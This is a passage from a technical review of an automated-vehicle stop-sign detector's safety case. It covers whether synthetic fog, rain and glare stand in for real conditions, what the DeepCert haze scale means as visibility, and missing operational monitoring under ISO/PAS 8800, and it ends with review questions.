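The developers created the synthetic images with simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, and checked a random sample of the AI's images for relevance and accuracy. A person can judge whether an image looks like rain, but the safety argument depends on whether the image is as difficult for the detector as real rain, which is harder to judge by eye.

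In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared models that classify every pixel of a street scene, checking whether those that did well on artificially degraded images also did well on photographs taken in real bad conditions. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of scores rise together perfectly.

| Artificial effect | Real condition | Correlation |
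|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial fog predicted performance in real fog less well than artificial frost did. Artificial snow was the best predictor of the four even though it looked different from real snow, which is a reason to distrust visual checks. Averaged over 15 artificial effects, the correlation was 0.76, and Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests are useful for comparing models overall.

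These results don't transfer directly to the stop-sign detector, because the models did a different task and the artificial effects did not include rain or glare. Even a perfect correlation would not show that miss rates are equal on synthetic and real images, because every model could do better on the synthetic ones by the same amount. The earlier check of artificial fog against real foggy frames is therefore still necessary, as are similar checks for rain and glare.

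The verification data may have the same weakness, because the independent team that created it also used synthetic effects where real images were unavailable. If both teams used the same formula for fog, the detector could have learned to handle fog generated that way, and the test would overestimate its performance in real fog.

### What 0.5 on the haze scale means

Hawkins considers fog particularly challenging for this vehicle's sensors. The main evidence is that the selected model keeps the required mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The test method comes from Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, and blends every pixel x with a single fog colour C:

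$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\,C$$

The DeepCert paper describes ε as only "a proxy for the density of the haze". The image is unchanged at ε = 0 and is one solid colour at ε = 1.

The result supports the robustness requirement only if fog on the routes stays below 0.5. In their later paper on AMLAS, Paterson and colleagues state this premise and call the plot illustrative. Hawkins's document omits the premise and grades fog only as none, low, medium or high, so readers can't tell which grade 0.5 corresponds to.

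A standard physical model of fog gives a rough conversion. If V is the visibility and d the distance to the sign, both in metres, the haze in front of the sign is about

$$\varepsilon = 1 - e^{-3d/V}$$

| Visibility | Haze in front of a sign 80 m away | Distance at which haze reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.21 | 231 m |
| 350 m | 0.50 | 81 m |
| 200 m | 0.70 | 46 m |
| 100 m | 0.91 | 23 m |

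SR1 covers signs up to 80 metres away, so the haze result supports it only when visibility is at least about 350 metres. When visibility is 100 metres, the result covers only the last 23 metres before the sign, which is the Highway Code's stopping distance for 30 mph. The conversion is approximate, partly because camera software adjusts brightness, but it suggests that the tested range excludes much of what a driver would call fog.

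The original DeepCert experiments raise further questions for a reviewer:

- They used classifiers of small crops of seven German speed-limit signs. One was called model 3B, and Hawkins's selected model is "Model 3b", so it is worth asking whether the plot really comes from the stop-sign detector.
- Formal verification, which checks every haze level up to a limit, covered only small models. For one image from another dataset, it found an error at a haze level of 0.07, whereas ordinary testing had found none below 0.365. The model had recovered in between, so passing a test at 0.5 does not guarantee correct answers at every lower level.
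- The two most accurate sign classifiers labelled a completely hazed image "50 km/h". Their accuracy on real 50 km/h signs therefore hardly fell as haze increased. A reviewer should ask for false detections in haze as well as misses.

Hawkins also wants the detector to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver, but the haze result includes no human comparison. The document's summary suggests letting the system operate only up to a certain level of fog. This could become a monitored condition: "If measured visibility falls below 400 metres, the vehicle goes into a safe state." The developer would need evidence that the vehicle can measure visibility accurately enough.

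### Whether the document covers operation

The document covers only the stages before operation, which its summary lists as safety requirements, data management, design and implementation, and verification. It quotes some ISO/PAS 8800 requirements that concern operation, such as taking account of dataset problems that appear after deployment, but does not illustrate them. The only check while the vehicle is driving rejects unsuitable images, so none of the nine decisions in the table has a complete monitored condition.

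The AMLAS paper's deployment example for this detector concerns software. The vehicle runs a lighter software library than the one used in development. The lighter library stores the model's weights less precisely, so engineers repeat the verification tests on the vehicle's hardware. These tests can reveal whether the conversion damaged the model, but they cannot reveal a dataset shift because they use the same images as before.

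The final draft of ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), has separate subclauses on dataset safety analysis, dataset maintenance, and virtual versus physical testing. Hawkins quotes the requirement for a dataset safety analysis but does not present one. In a real project, that analysis would be a natural place to identify most of the shifts in the table. A fuller official example may come from an ISO project that began in June 2026, listed in DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

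### Review questions

1. Where does each dataset come from, and does it contain whole camera frames from the country of use?
2. Does each validation statement address the shift itself, or only something easier to check, such as resolution or the number of samples?
3. Which signs on the planned routes have no images, and how well does the detector find each sign in a merged class?
4. Have real images confirmed that the synthetic weather is difficult enough, and did training and verification use the same method to create it?
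5. What does each test scale mean in physical units, and how often will service exceed the tested range?
6. Which version of the regulations do the labels follow, and who watches for amendments?
7. Which premises will somebody check after release, with what threshold and response?
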